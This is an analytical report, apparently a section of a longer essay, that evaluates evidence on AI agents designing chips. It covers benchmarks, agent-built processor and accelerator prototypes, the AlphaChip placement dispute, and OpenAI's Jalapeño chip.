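Agents already do well at the narrower job of choosing settings for layout software. Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026) describe one that matched the results of Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method, in about 40 percent fewer iterations. *OpenLayout* (2026) introduces a test covering both single commands and complete runs through physical design, using commercial tools and manufacturing processes such as TSMC's 28-nanometre process. That process is more than a decade old, and a leading-edge AI chip is many thousands of times larger than PicoRV32.

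### General ability and chip-design scores

The argument holds only if models with greater general ability are also better at chip design. Nobody seems to have published a correlation between a general capability index and scores on chip-design tests, so the evidence has to come from comparing models within each test.

Models with much greater general ability do score higher on chip design tests. In ChipBench, the pass rate for writing RTL rose from 8.2 percent for GPT-3.5 to 10.4 for GPT-4o, 24.8 for GPT-5 and 26.3 for GPT-5.2. In CVDP, Llama 3.1 scored 17.5 percent with 70 billion parameters and 22.8 percent with 405 billion, a modest gain for a model almost six times as large.

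But there are many exceptions. OpenAI's o1 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but scored 20 percent on CVDP, compared with Claude's 34 percent. In ChipBench, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 19.3 percent and the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 12.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 1.1 percent, behind GPT-3.5, though a result that low may reflect a problem with the format of its answers. In AIChipBench, Sol 5.6 did better than Astra 6, a later OpenAI model. Fable 5.1 was the worst of the four models at producing a correct design but the best at speeding one up.

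Some of this is noise. Just six tasks account for a third of ChipBench's average, so solving one more of them raises a model's score by 5.6 points, more than the gap between Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2. AIChipBench has far more data, but its four models are all near the frontier, and differences in training easily outweigh small differences in general ability.

Very small models can also do well when software repairs their code. Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows*, tested open models on 50 tasks with this kind of repair. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, produced valid code 80 percent of the time, the highest rate of the models tested. Its circuits worked about as often as those of a model with 8 billion parameters.

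The data support a link between general ability and skill at chip design when the models are far apart, but they are too limited to show how strong it is. They also can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of RTL that developers may have added to the training data.

### General models and specialised ones

The best-known evidence that general ability is not enough, and that a chip company can gain from training its own model, is ChipNeMo, which Nvidia presented in 2023. Nvidia trained Meta's Llama 2 further on its own internal documents and code. The version with 70 billion parameters beat GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for EDA tools, and came close to it at summarising bug reports. These results show that a company's own data can make up for a weaker general model, although none of the tasks involves designing a circuit.

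There seems to be no published comparison of ChipNeMo with current general models. *ChipExpert* (2024), an open model trained for chip design, was also compared with GPT-4, using questions about the field rather than tests of whether its designs worked. It is therefore unknown whether specialised training still gives an advantage over general models.

The newer tests mostly evaluate systems that combine a general model with specialised software. One such system, MAGE, uses separate agents to write, debug and choose between designs. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 37.4 percent on ChipBench's RTL tasks. The highest score by any DeepSeek model on its own was 29.3 percent with one attempt and 38.2 percent with ten. Much of MAGE's advantage may therefore come from making more attempts.

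### Public designs and missing work

Models may have seen the answers to some tests during training, which researchers call contamination. VerilogEval is the most exposed because its problems come mainly from HDLBits, a public teaching website, as *VHDLSuite* (2026) notes. ChipBench takes its designs from open-source processors and programming sites. CVDP's engineers wrote new problems, but Nvidia has since published them, so later models could have trained on them. AIChipBench is better protected because it tests designs on hidden inputs and scores them against its own exact arithmetic specification. Contamination would raise scores, so it can't explain low ones.

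The tests also leave out most of the decisions that determine whether a chip is any good. AIChipBench fixes in advance how the design is divided into modules, and agents did better when they also had a working accelerator to adapt. On the four decoders they attempted both ways, they succeeded in 58 percent of attempts with an accelerator and 34 percent without. HSCO-Bench lets agents choose what to build, but they mostly made cautious choices. Build-A-Chip-Bench, which ChipAgents introduced in October 2026, covers more of the design process, from a description of the computing work to a finished layout.

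Testing how well an agent can verify a whole chip is harder, because the scorer would need to know about bugs the agent had missed. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) came closer than most in *CHIA*, where agents added features to an existing open-source processor. The modified processor then ran more than 25 trillion instructions of standard test programs without an error. This is strong evidence that the new features worked, but people had already designed and debugged the original processor.

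Public tests can't include what chip companies keep secret. Siddharth Garg of New York University said in NYU's *DAC 2025* that little hardware data is public, and that power, performance and area are much harder to measure than success in software. Chip companies could build private tests from their past projects, including the bugs that made it into manufactured chips, but they have little reason to publish the results.

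## Prototype chips designed by AI agents

Most benchmark tasks cover one part of a chip designer's job. Since late 2025, several startups, academics and individuals have had agents carry a whole design from a written brief to a layout or a working FPGA. Their accounts are case reports, mostly by people who built the agents and in some cases sell them. The projects are easiest to compare by what people supplied, what the AI did, how the result was checked and how close the design came to a manufactured chip.

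### A processor learned from examples

The first case predates chip-design agents and involved no language model or human-written RTL. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023) gave their program only examples of the outputs a processor should produce for particular instructions and register contents. The program had to find a circuit with 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits that matched the examples and also produced the right outputs for inputs outside them.

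The program begins by guessing that an output bit is always 0 or always 1. If randomly chosen examples contradict the guess, it picks an input bit x and splits the problem in two:

F = (not x) · F₀ + x · F₁

F₀ is the circuit when x is 0, and F₁ is the circuit when x is 1. The program guesses again for each half and keeps splitting until its guesses match the examples. It also merges branches that behave the same way, because otherwise the circuit would grow far too large.

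This method produced a processor for RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of commands a processor must carry out), in under five hours. Cheng and colleagues estimate that an equivalent design would take about 5,000 hours of human work. The manufactured chip ran at 300 MHz, started Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. But the method needs a source of correct outputs, so it suits instruction sets that already exist. To get a faster version with a two-stage pipeline, the team also had to supply internal states from a pipelined design.

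Language models were much less capable chip designers in 2023, when *GPT4AIGChip* used them to design AI accelerators. The models needed a library of worked examples, and people had to correct the connections between modules and assemble the final design. The system did not cover verification.

### VerCore

In March 2026, Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had taken a RISC-V processor called VerCore from a written brief to a finished layout in 12 hours without human help. The 219-word brief specified a five-stage pipeline, in which up to five instructions are in progress at once, each at a different stage. It also specified a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz and a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The agent had to maximise the processor's score on CoreMark, a small standard test of processor speed. Verkor also supplied the RISC-V manuals, open-source layout software and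 Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

The agent wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by working through cases one clock cycle at a time. It wrote and tested each module separately, then ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared its register contents and memory accesses with Spike's. Once the programs passed, it produced layouts and used the timing reports to rework the RTL.

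Krishna and colleagues describe one bug in detail. In a test program, VerCore's third register write should have gone to register 2, but VerCore wrote a different value to register 5. The agent converted a recording of 403 signals into a table, wrote a Python script to find the first mismatch, and worked out which instructions the processor had been executing at that moment. One of them was a jump, and VerCore had correctly gone to the new address. However, a pipelined processor fetches the instruction after a jump before it has processed the jump, and must then discard that instruction. VerCore failed to do so, and the unwanted instruction wrote to register 5. The agent traced the fault to the logic that should have cleared the pipeline, fixed it and repeated the test.

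This is a well-known kind of bug, and the Spike simulator made it much easier to find by providing the correct result at every step. A chip with a new architecture has no such simulator until someone writes one, and that simulator may have bugs too.

VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, slightly below its target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare this to an Intel Celeron SU2300 from 2011, which ran at 1.2 GHz. The comparison is generous, because CoreMark is so small that it hardly tests a processor's memory system, and VerCore has no caches. The clock speed is also an estimate. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* points out that the agent used ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but doesn't match any real factory's. One reader, who said they design chips, commented that a processor of this size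 is a job for one or two people, which is a fairer comparison than the teams of hundreds who work on a leading-edge chip.

The agent explored more thoroughly than a small team probably would. It built some versions that lose one clock cycle at each branch and others that lose two, took each version to a layout, and found that the one-cycle design could meet the clock target despite its longer critical path.

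### VerTQ

Verkor's next major design was closer to the hardware that matters for the chip argument. As a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which can take up a lot of memory. Google's TurboQuant algorithm compresses this cache. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that Verkor's agent designed VerTQ, an accelerator that uses TurboQuant to shrink the cache by a factor of 4.3 and performs the model's attention calculations directly on the compressed data.

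Verkor gave the agent the TurboQuant research paper, an existing software version and about a page of instructions. The instructions specified the FPGA, the clock speed, the number formats and the language model to use for testing. Over 80 hours, the agent chose an architecture, wrote and tested the modules, produced a layout for the FPGA and connected a simulation of the hardware to vLLM, a program for running language models. The design has 5,129 floating-point units and took 12 times as many tokens to produce as VerCore.

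Checking VerTQ was harder because there was no exact right answer. The hardware rounds numbers differently from the software, so a small discrepancy can be harmless or a sign of a bug. The agent therefore had to investigate each one. Most were reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and hardware resources, but one came from a fault in a circuit that calculates exponentials. The circuit's approximation was too crude for some inputs, so the agent replaced it with a more accurate one.

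The biggest gap in the testing was the lack of long texts, where VerTQ's compression of the cache would be most useful. Simulation was so slow that the only test through all 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-4B used a context of 64 tokens, or about 50 words. Krishna and colleagues say that more computing power would allow tests with 32,000 tokens. The FPGA layout met its target of 125 MHz, but the instructions left the connection to a physical FPGA for later.

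Two of three smaller designs took more tokens than the whole VerCore processor. A circuit that adds and subtracts floating-point numbers took twice as many, largely because the agent tested it on 918,000 sets of inputs, and an encryption circuit took four times as many. Adding a feature to an existing network switch took fewer tokens than VerCore and less than four hours, but people wrote out in detail how the new hardware should work.

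As the designs grew, human review became the main bottleneck, so by Amdahl's law a faster agent would do little to shorten the project. The only remedy Krishna and colleagues found was for the designers to think through the limits on power, performance and area before the agent started.

### Redwood and Frostbite

In August 2026, the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models on robots, drones and other devices with limited power. According to *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and the company's AI system generated everything below that level in under two weeks, including the RTL, tests, formal proofs and the software that runs on the chip. After a change to the specification, the system could get revised hardware tested and running within 48 hours.

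Architect Labs says that every block reached over 95 percent coverage and that the first version it moved to an FPGA had no bugs. High coverage does not show that a design is correct, and the last few percent are usually the hardest to reach. The better evidence is that a small version of Redwood runs Llama and Qwen models with several billion parameters on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz, which is far faster than any simulation.

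The company's claim about efficiency is weaker. The company says Redwood would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano at about half the power, or 3.4 times the performance per watt. The Jetson figures are measurements, but the Redwood figures are projections from the FPGA to Samsung's 8-nanometre process. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie) calls the project "a prototype and a projection". NVIDIA is also improving the chip that Redwood is compared with. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) notes that NVIDIA had announced a successor that same week, due in the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the current model.

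Architect Labs also presents Redwood as an early case of AI improving its own hardware. According to 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, a model running on Redwood found improvements to the accelerator's timing and kernels, the small programs that do its calculations. The announcement does not give the size of the improvements. In 凤凰网's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026), the company's co-founder Ebrahim Hussain says the work is still at a very early stage.

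This is only a small part of the chip technology loop. The model would have made much the same suggestions if it had run on an NVIDIA chip, and Redwood is built to run small models, not to train more capable ones.

In November the company gave its agents more freedom in designing a processor called Frostbite. People chose 25 test programs, and the agents chose everything else, including the instruction set. The agents settled on interaction nets, according to Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026). In this approach, a program is a network of nodes and runs by rewriting connected pairs. The rewrites cannot interfere with one another, so the chip can do many at once without complex circuitry to find work that is safe to do in parallel.

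The company reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) splits this into 6.02 times on the ten programs that the agents used for tuning and 3.83 times on 15 programs withheld until the final test. The lower figure is still a large gain and is the better guide to new programs. But the conventional core used for comparison is unnamed and fairly modest, and the power figures come from models. Frostbite also cannot run existing software for Intel or Arm processors, and designing without that requirement is an advantage that commercial processor teams rarely have.

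### Cheaper projects by individuals and academics

Less than two months after the VerCore paper, one person with no institutional affiliation matched its clock speed. Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, used a public Claude Sonnet model on a single workstation. The agent began with a processor that completes each instruction in one cycle, then built a five-stage version that reached 1.55 GHz in the same academic process that Verkor used. The designs passed all 40 tests in a standard RISC-V set, both as RTL and as final logic gates. Four runs took a total of 2 hours and 34 minutes and cost $9.80 in tokens.

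Verkor has not published its costs, but Tom's Hardware reports that VerCore took "many tens of billions of tokens". Even at ten cents per million, 20 billion tokens would cost $2,000. Some of the difference in cost arises because Hsu's processor lacks VerCore's multiplication instructions and Verkor's agent took several alternative designs to layout. Still, a processor as simple as Hsu's does not require a specialised commercial agent.

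In a hobby project called auto-arch-tournament, an agent proposed changes to a RISC-V processor, and formal verification software rejected any that broke it. AI Beat's *When the Agent Designs the Chip* reports that 10 of 73 proposals made it into the design and together raised the processor's CoreMark score by 92 percent in under ten hours.

That score came from simulation and an estimated clock speed. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) of the University of Tokyo instead ran their designs on a physical FPGA. Their agents developed a very simple processor into one that can start three instructions per cycle and execute them out of order. A person set the goals, suggested the main directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design and wrote the RTL.

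The final processor scored 5.61 CoreMark points per MHz, 12 percent more than NaxRiscv, a public design made by people, but used more than twice as much logic. NaxRiscv's total score was about 7 percent higher because it ran at 155 MHz rather than 130, though on a faster grade of FPGA.

Testing on the physical FPGA exposed a problem that quick tests had missed. One modified design was faster over 10 rounds of CoreMark but took 10 percent more cycles over 8,000, so an agent relying on the short test would have adopted the slower processor. The processor records which memory reads should wait for earlier writes. Around round 238, it added an entry that forced a read to wait every time, and because the read always waited, the processor could not detect that the entry was unnecessary. A test on the FPGA took 25 minutes, including preparing the design, compared with nearly four hours in simulation.

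*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project in which Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed five Claude agents on consumer subscriptions. In five weeks the agents produced a large body of mathematics, a compiler and a small RISC-V processor, and Hickey submitted the processor for manufacture. He never reviewed the agents' proofs. A small, independent program called the Lean kernel checked every proof, and Hickey checked whether the statements being proved were the ones he wanted.

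The machine-checked proofs cover only part of the chip. In the version submitted in August 2026, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from sources that the Lean kernel had checked, and the rest came from RTL that the agents wrote in the ordinary way. Other software then checked that the logic gates matched the RTL, but that check cannot show that the RTL itself is correct.

### What went wrong

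Verkor is unusually open about its agent's mistakes. The first version sometimes reasoned about Verilog as if it were ordinary software, which a computer executes one line after another. In a chip, all the circuits the code describes operate at the same time. The agent once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the circuit, but the delay depends on how many gates a signal passes through. Krishna and colleagues attribute such errors to the large amount of software in the models' training data. The agent eventually corrected them using the timing reports, but this took extra time and tokens.

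The agent also made poor architectural choices early on. Its first designs for passing results between pipeline stages were often too slow, which it discovered only after seeing the layout. Once, when a design missed its clock target, the agent began a major restructuring of the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. An experienced engineer would avoid many of these mistakes.

The agent needed a very precise specification. Without a limit on cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor that met every other requirement. Knowing to include that limit takes considerable knowledge of processors. Verkor estimated that five to ten experts would have to guide the agent to a production-ready chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

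Krishna and colleagues say that the second version largely solved the problems with architecture. The much looser instructions it received for VerTQ support this claim. But it still proposed complicated changes to the RTL where a small change to a layout script would have worked, and it sometimes aimed for an unrealistic clock speed. Architect Labs had similar trouble with Frostbite. Its agents wrote a 141-page description of the chip, which the company deleted after the first RTL showed that many of the numbers were physically impossible.

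### Whether the agents had seen the answers

Many RISC-V processors are public, so the models behind VerCore had probably seen some of them in training. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this objection but call it specious. It deserves more weight, because a five-stage RISC-V processor is a common student project, and a model that can reproduce one may be unable to design anything new.

Some evidence suggests that the agents did not simply copy public designs. VerCore scores about 2.2 CoreMark points per MHz and the public VexRiscv processor scores 2.57, so the agent did not just reproduce the best design available, though the two scores come from different set-ups. Itoh and Kadomoto's processor scored higher on this measure than the public designs they compared it with.

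VerTQ is a better reply because Krishna and colleagues know of no other hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent had no complete design to copy. It did have a software version to translate, and its training data surely covered floating-point units and standard ways of computing attention. Human engineers also build new chips largely from known parts, so this doesn't weaken the result much. But it limits what we can infer from VerTQ about leading-edge AI chips, because much of the relevant knowledge has never been public. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers have hardly tested whether these methods carry over to the hardware that trains and runs large models.

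### One success and many unknown attempts

A single success proves that an agent can take a simple processor from a brief to a layout, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Krishna and colleagues tested their second system on many designs, but they present only four and do not report how the others turned out. Researchers who do count failures count failed proposals within a successful project. For instance, Itoh and Kadomoto's agents tried 29 designs to find three improvements. Nobody has published a list of whole projects that an agent started and abandoned.

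The time savings are equally uncertain, since no team of engineers did the same job without an agent. A fair trial would give the same specification to teams with and without an agent, and count the hours people spend writing the specification and reviewing the result. Only Hickey measured this kind of work carefully. He was engaged for about 37 hours over the last five days of the project, so directing the agents was close to a full-time job.

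Verkor rebuilt its software and switched to newer models between VerCore and VerTQ, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. This matters for the chip argument because step 3 predicts that agents will get better at chip design as models improve, even if nobody improves the software around the models.

### From layout to silicon

As of early December 2026, there is no public report that anyone has manufactured any of the 2026 designs.

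| Design | Furthest test | Manufactured? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' processor (2023) | Ran Linux on the finished chip | Yes |
| VerCore | Simulation and a layout for an academic process | No |
| VerTQ | Simulation and a layout for an FPGA | No |
| Redwood | Ran language models on an FPGA | No |
| Frostbite | Simulation and a complete layout | No |
| Hsu's processor | Simulation of the final logic gates | No |
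| Itoh and Kadomoto's processor | Ran benchmarks on an FPGA | No |
| Hickey's processor | Proofs and automatic comparisons of the layout stages | Submitted |

The 2023 processor is a counterexample to Tom's Hardware's claim that no AI-designed chip exists in physical silicon. Itoh and Kadomoto also mention ChatCPU, a 2024 system that used a language model to help design a RISC-V processor. ChatCPU's developers reported a tape-out.

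Verkor could not manufacture VerCore from its current layout, because no factory uses the ASAP7 rules. Verkor would have to repeat the physical design for a real process, which might change the clock speed. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip at over $30 million, which helps explain why startups stop at an FPGA. An FPGA can reveal errors in the logic, but it cannot confirm the final chip's power use or clock speed, and the claims for Redwood and Frostbite depend on those figures.

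Hickey avoided most of the cost by using Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one manufacturing run. His design takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. The service expects to deliver the chip in May 2027.

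## AI in commercial chip projects

Established chip companies give AI a much smaller part of the work than the startups do, but they use the results in chips that are manufactured. Google has done this the longest. Since 2020 it has used a reinforcement learning program, now called AlphaChip, to lay out parts of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it uses to train and run its AI models.

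### How AlphaChip places a chip's largest parts

Early in physical design, engineers decide where to put the macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays. The much smaller logic gates, often millions of them, go in between. If the macros are poorly placed, wires have to take long detours, which slow signals and use more power.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, turned this task into something like a board game. The program divides a section of the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. When all the macros are down, simpler software spreads clusters of logic gates around them and calculates a cost. In the version that outside researchers later tested, the cost was

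cost = W + 0.5D + 0.5C

W is the estimated length of wire, D measures how densely the components are packed, and C measures how crowded the wires are. A lower cost gives a higher reward, so over many attempts the program learns which moves lead to good layouts. The cost only approximates the quality of the final chip, because routing every wire after each attempt would take far too long.

AlphaChip can learn from earlier designs. Google trained it on 20 TPU blocks, or sections of a chip, before giving it new ones. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, a public RISC-V processor, an untrained version needed 48 hours to approach what the trained version produced in six.

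The 2021 paper reported that in under six hours the program produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers in power, performance and area. Slides by Goldie and Mirhoseini compare the two on one block of the fourth-generation TPU. The engineers took six to eight weeks and used 57.07 metres of wire. The program took 24 hours and used 55.42 metres, 2.9 percent less, with about the same number of violations of the factory's rules. The time saving is much more impressive than the improvement in layout, but it applies to one step on one block. Engineers work on many blocks in parallel, so the whole chip would not be ready six weeks sooner.

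Google says AlphaChip supplied 10 layouts for the TPU v5e, 15 for the v5p and 25 for the next generation, Trillium. These are cases of AI helping to design AI chips. However, AlphaChip only places macros, so its success would not show that general models become better chip designers as they get larger.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics accept that Google used these layouts, but dispute that they were better than those existing software could have produced. Google's best evidence is a blind study from May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked unlabelled layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two commercial programs, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip ranked above one program on 13 blocks, below it on four and level with it on three. It ranked above the other program on 15 blocks,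 below it on one and level with it on four. Google has not named the programs because their licences forbid public comparisons, and outsiders cannot repeat the study because the TPU blocks are secret.

In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) argued that the 2021 paper had compared its method with weak competitors. One was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. Markov pointed out that Google's version lacked two useful kinds of move. He also objected that the paper gave results for only five TPU blocks, that its six-hour figure excluded the time spent training on earlier designs, and that its cost formula ignores whether signals arrive on time.

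Markov's article relied mainly on two earlier studies. A second group at Google wrote one of them, and Google declined to publish it. Markov co-wrote that study but did not say so in the article. He works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The article's publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, has since attached an expression of concern to the article and is investigating the disclosure.

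In the other study, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of Google's program and tested it on public designs in 2023. Goldie and colleagues replied that this was not a fair test of AlphaChip. The San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier designs, used 26 computer processes to collect experience instead of 512, and stopped some runs before the program had finished learning. The test designs were also for 45- and 12-nanometre chips, while Google's work was at 7 nanometres and below.

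Most of these objections were reasonable, and the team ran the tests again. In the late-2025 version of Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, AlphaChip starts from the trained model that Google released in August 2024. It uses 256 processes to collect training data and trains for twice as many rounds as Google suggests. Some of the designs use a 7-nanometre process. The table gives results for two processors in the academic ASAP7 process. Lateness is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines.

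| Method | Ariane: wire | Ariane: lateness | BlackParrot: wire | BlackParrot: lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 m | 105 ns | 8.88 m | 1,449 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 m | 141 ns | 7.27 m | 425 ns |
| RePlAce, academic software | 0.92 m | 124 ns | 6.72 m | 590 ns |
| Cadence's commercial software | 0.84 m | 146 ns | 6.10 m | 240 ns |
| Human expert | 1.18 m | 82 ns | 6.52 m | 357 ns |

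On BlackParrot, the larger design, AlphaChip came last on both measures. Across all nine combinations of design and process, Cadence's software used the least wire in eight. Annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven, but by the team's count AlphaChip had less lateness than annealing in six. That lead may be partly luck, because when the team trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane, lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, a wider gap than any between methods on that design. The score that AlphaChip minimises was also almost uncorrelated with lateness.

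AlphaChip also used far more computing time than the alternatives. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues estimate that it used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours on the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, compared with 896 for annealing and less than three for Cadence's software.

Some disagreement remains. The San Diego team still used half as many GPUs and collecting processes as the 2021 paper, though it cites Google's own research to argue that this affects speed, not quality. ASAP7 is not a real factory process, and TPU blocks may suit AlphaChip better than the processors the team tested do. Kahng also helped create RePlAce, one of the competing methods. But he did not start out as an opponent. He wrote a favourable commentary to accompany the 2021 paper and later retracted the commentary.

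Google could settle much of this dispute by publishing results on the same public designs. Its 2024 reply came before the new tests, and Google did not provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them. The critics now have the better evidence on public designs. The only evidence on TPU blocks comes from Google, and the comparison with commercial software is from 2020.

Google's use of AlphaChip in its TPUs does not settle whether it is better than other tools. Markov suggests that Google may have used it on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed, since companies often use their own tools even when better ones exist. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say they took a long time to win the TPU team's trust. The layouts must have been good enough to manufacture, but Google has not published how much faster or more efficient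 they made any TPU.

### AlphaEvolve's small gains for Gemini

Google's later work used a general model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to code. A program scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The method works wherever software can score the results.

AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the Verilog code for a heavily optimised TPU circuit that helps to multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI. TPU engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in a forthcoming chip. However, Google's researchers noted that the software that converts RTL into logic gates had independently found the same saving. The change shows that a language model can safely improve production RTL, but it may have made no difference to the finished chip.

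AlphaEvolve was more useful for software. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that fit a TPU's memory. This made one kernel used in training Gemini 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. A 23 percent speed-up reduces a kernel's running time by about 19 percent, so by Amdahl's law this kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of training time.

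This is one full cycle of a feedback loop, since one version of Gemini made the next cheaper to train. It did not require a new chip, so the benefit arrived almost at once. But the gain was small. If the computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it rises by 1 percent about every four days. Google would need a steady supply of such improvements for them to matter much, and the easiest ones probably come first.

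### What AI did for OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is the most important commercial case so far because general models helped with several stages of developing a leading-edge AI chip. It runs trained models, but OpenAI did not design it to train them, so the company still depends on Nvidia and others for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

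OpenAI did the core design of Jalapeño, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom, which has long experience of building custom chips, turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, while Celestica worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI's June announcement (2026) said only that its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process", but the company gave more detail in August.

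In the design itself, the team used AI mainly on arithmetic circuits. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the team used an internal model with XLS, a hardware description language. OpenAI says AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix engines by 10 percent and its SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8 percent. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds that these circuits had better timing and power use than the first versions, but that OpenAI did not specify the test conditions.

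A 10 percent reduction in the area of a circuit that a chip repeats many times is valuable because designers can fit in more copies. But the percentages apply only to those two kinds of block, and OpenAI has not published how much of the main die they fill. If they filled half of it, the saving would be 4 or 5 percent of the die's area.

AI also helped check the design. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports remarks at an industry event by Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work and co-wrote the 2021 AlphaChip paper. He said each engineer can start hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the tools' logs, look for the causes of problems, adjust the settings and try again. This is closer to automating engineers' routine work than to replacing the engineers. The agents may also explain how OpenAI could make major changes to the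 RTL up to the day it was frozen, which is normally risky because each change requires new checks.

AI did its most independent work in programming the chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's engineers used its coding agent, Codex, to get three open models running well within two months, though these models were not part of the original plan for the chip. For selected parts of one of them, GPT-OSS, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts, but the model as a whole sped up by less.

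The designers had planned for this by giving the chip a simple, predictable structure that makes it easier for AI to decide where to put data and when to move it. They could also accept some features that are tedious for people to program. Shan and colleagues describe kernels of up to about 3,000 lines, written in a style close to assembly language. They report that throughput in some settings more than doubled in less than two weeks. A new chip is of little use until its software works, so faster programming could bring extra compute into use sooner even if the chip took just as long to design.

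### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. Shan and colleagues give a figure of about 16 months, counting from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Both figures can be correct because OpenAI starts counting later. According to ServeTheHome's notes on OpenAI's talk, the nine months began with the first RTL, and the architectural concept dates from late 2024.

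| Starting point | Approximate date | Months to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring | Mid-2024 | 16 |
| Architectural concept | Late 2024 | 11 to 13 |
| First RTL | Early 2025 | 9 |

Futurum Group considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a leading AI chip. Jalapeño was five to 13 months faster than that measured from the concept, and two to eight months faster measured from the first hiring. Comparing the nine months with the 18 to 24 would exaggerate the saving, because the nine months exclude the time OpenAI spent deciding what to build.

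Even the smaller saving is impressive for a new team, but nobody can tell how much of it came from AI. OpenAI did not have a second team design the same chip without AI, and it has not published how many hours the agents saved at each stage. Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging methods that such chips need, partly through its work on Google's TPUs. Shan and colleagues also credit a very strong team, pragmatic design choices and a lot of money, though they give no figure. A company can spend money to finish a chip faster by hiring more engineers, licensing finished components and running more simulations at once.

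OpenAI's choice of product probably also helped. Jalapeño did not have to run software written for earlier chips, and OpenAI knew in detail what work the chip would do. Futurum Group, which advises technology companies and used AI to help write its article, suggests watching whether the second generation takes less time. That would be better evidence, but the team's experience and its ability to reuse parts of the first design could also shorten the work.

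### How good the chip is

In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did more work per watt than Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 at peak throughput: 1.9 times as much on GPT-OSS, 1.7 times on DeepSeek R1 and 1.5 times on Kimi K2.5, the largest of the three models. The Nvidia hardware took 1.7 to 3.6 times as long to respond.

OpenAI calculated work per watt from each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by these ratings gives the work per chip. On that measure, Jalapeño does about 11 percent more than the GB200 on GPT-OSS, but 17 percent less than the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and 23 percent less on Kimi K2.5. Its advantage is that it uses less electricity, which suits OpenAI because the power supply to its data centres limits how much computing it can do.

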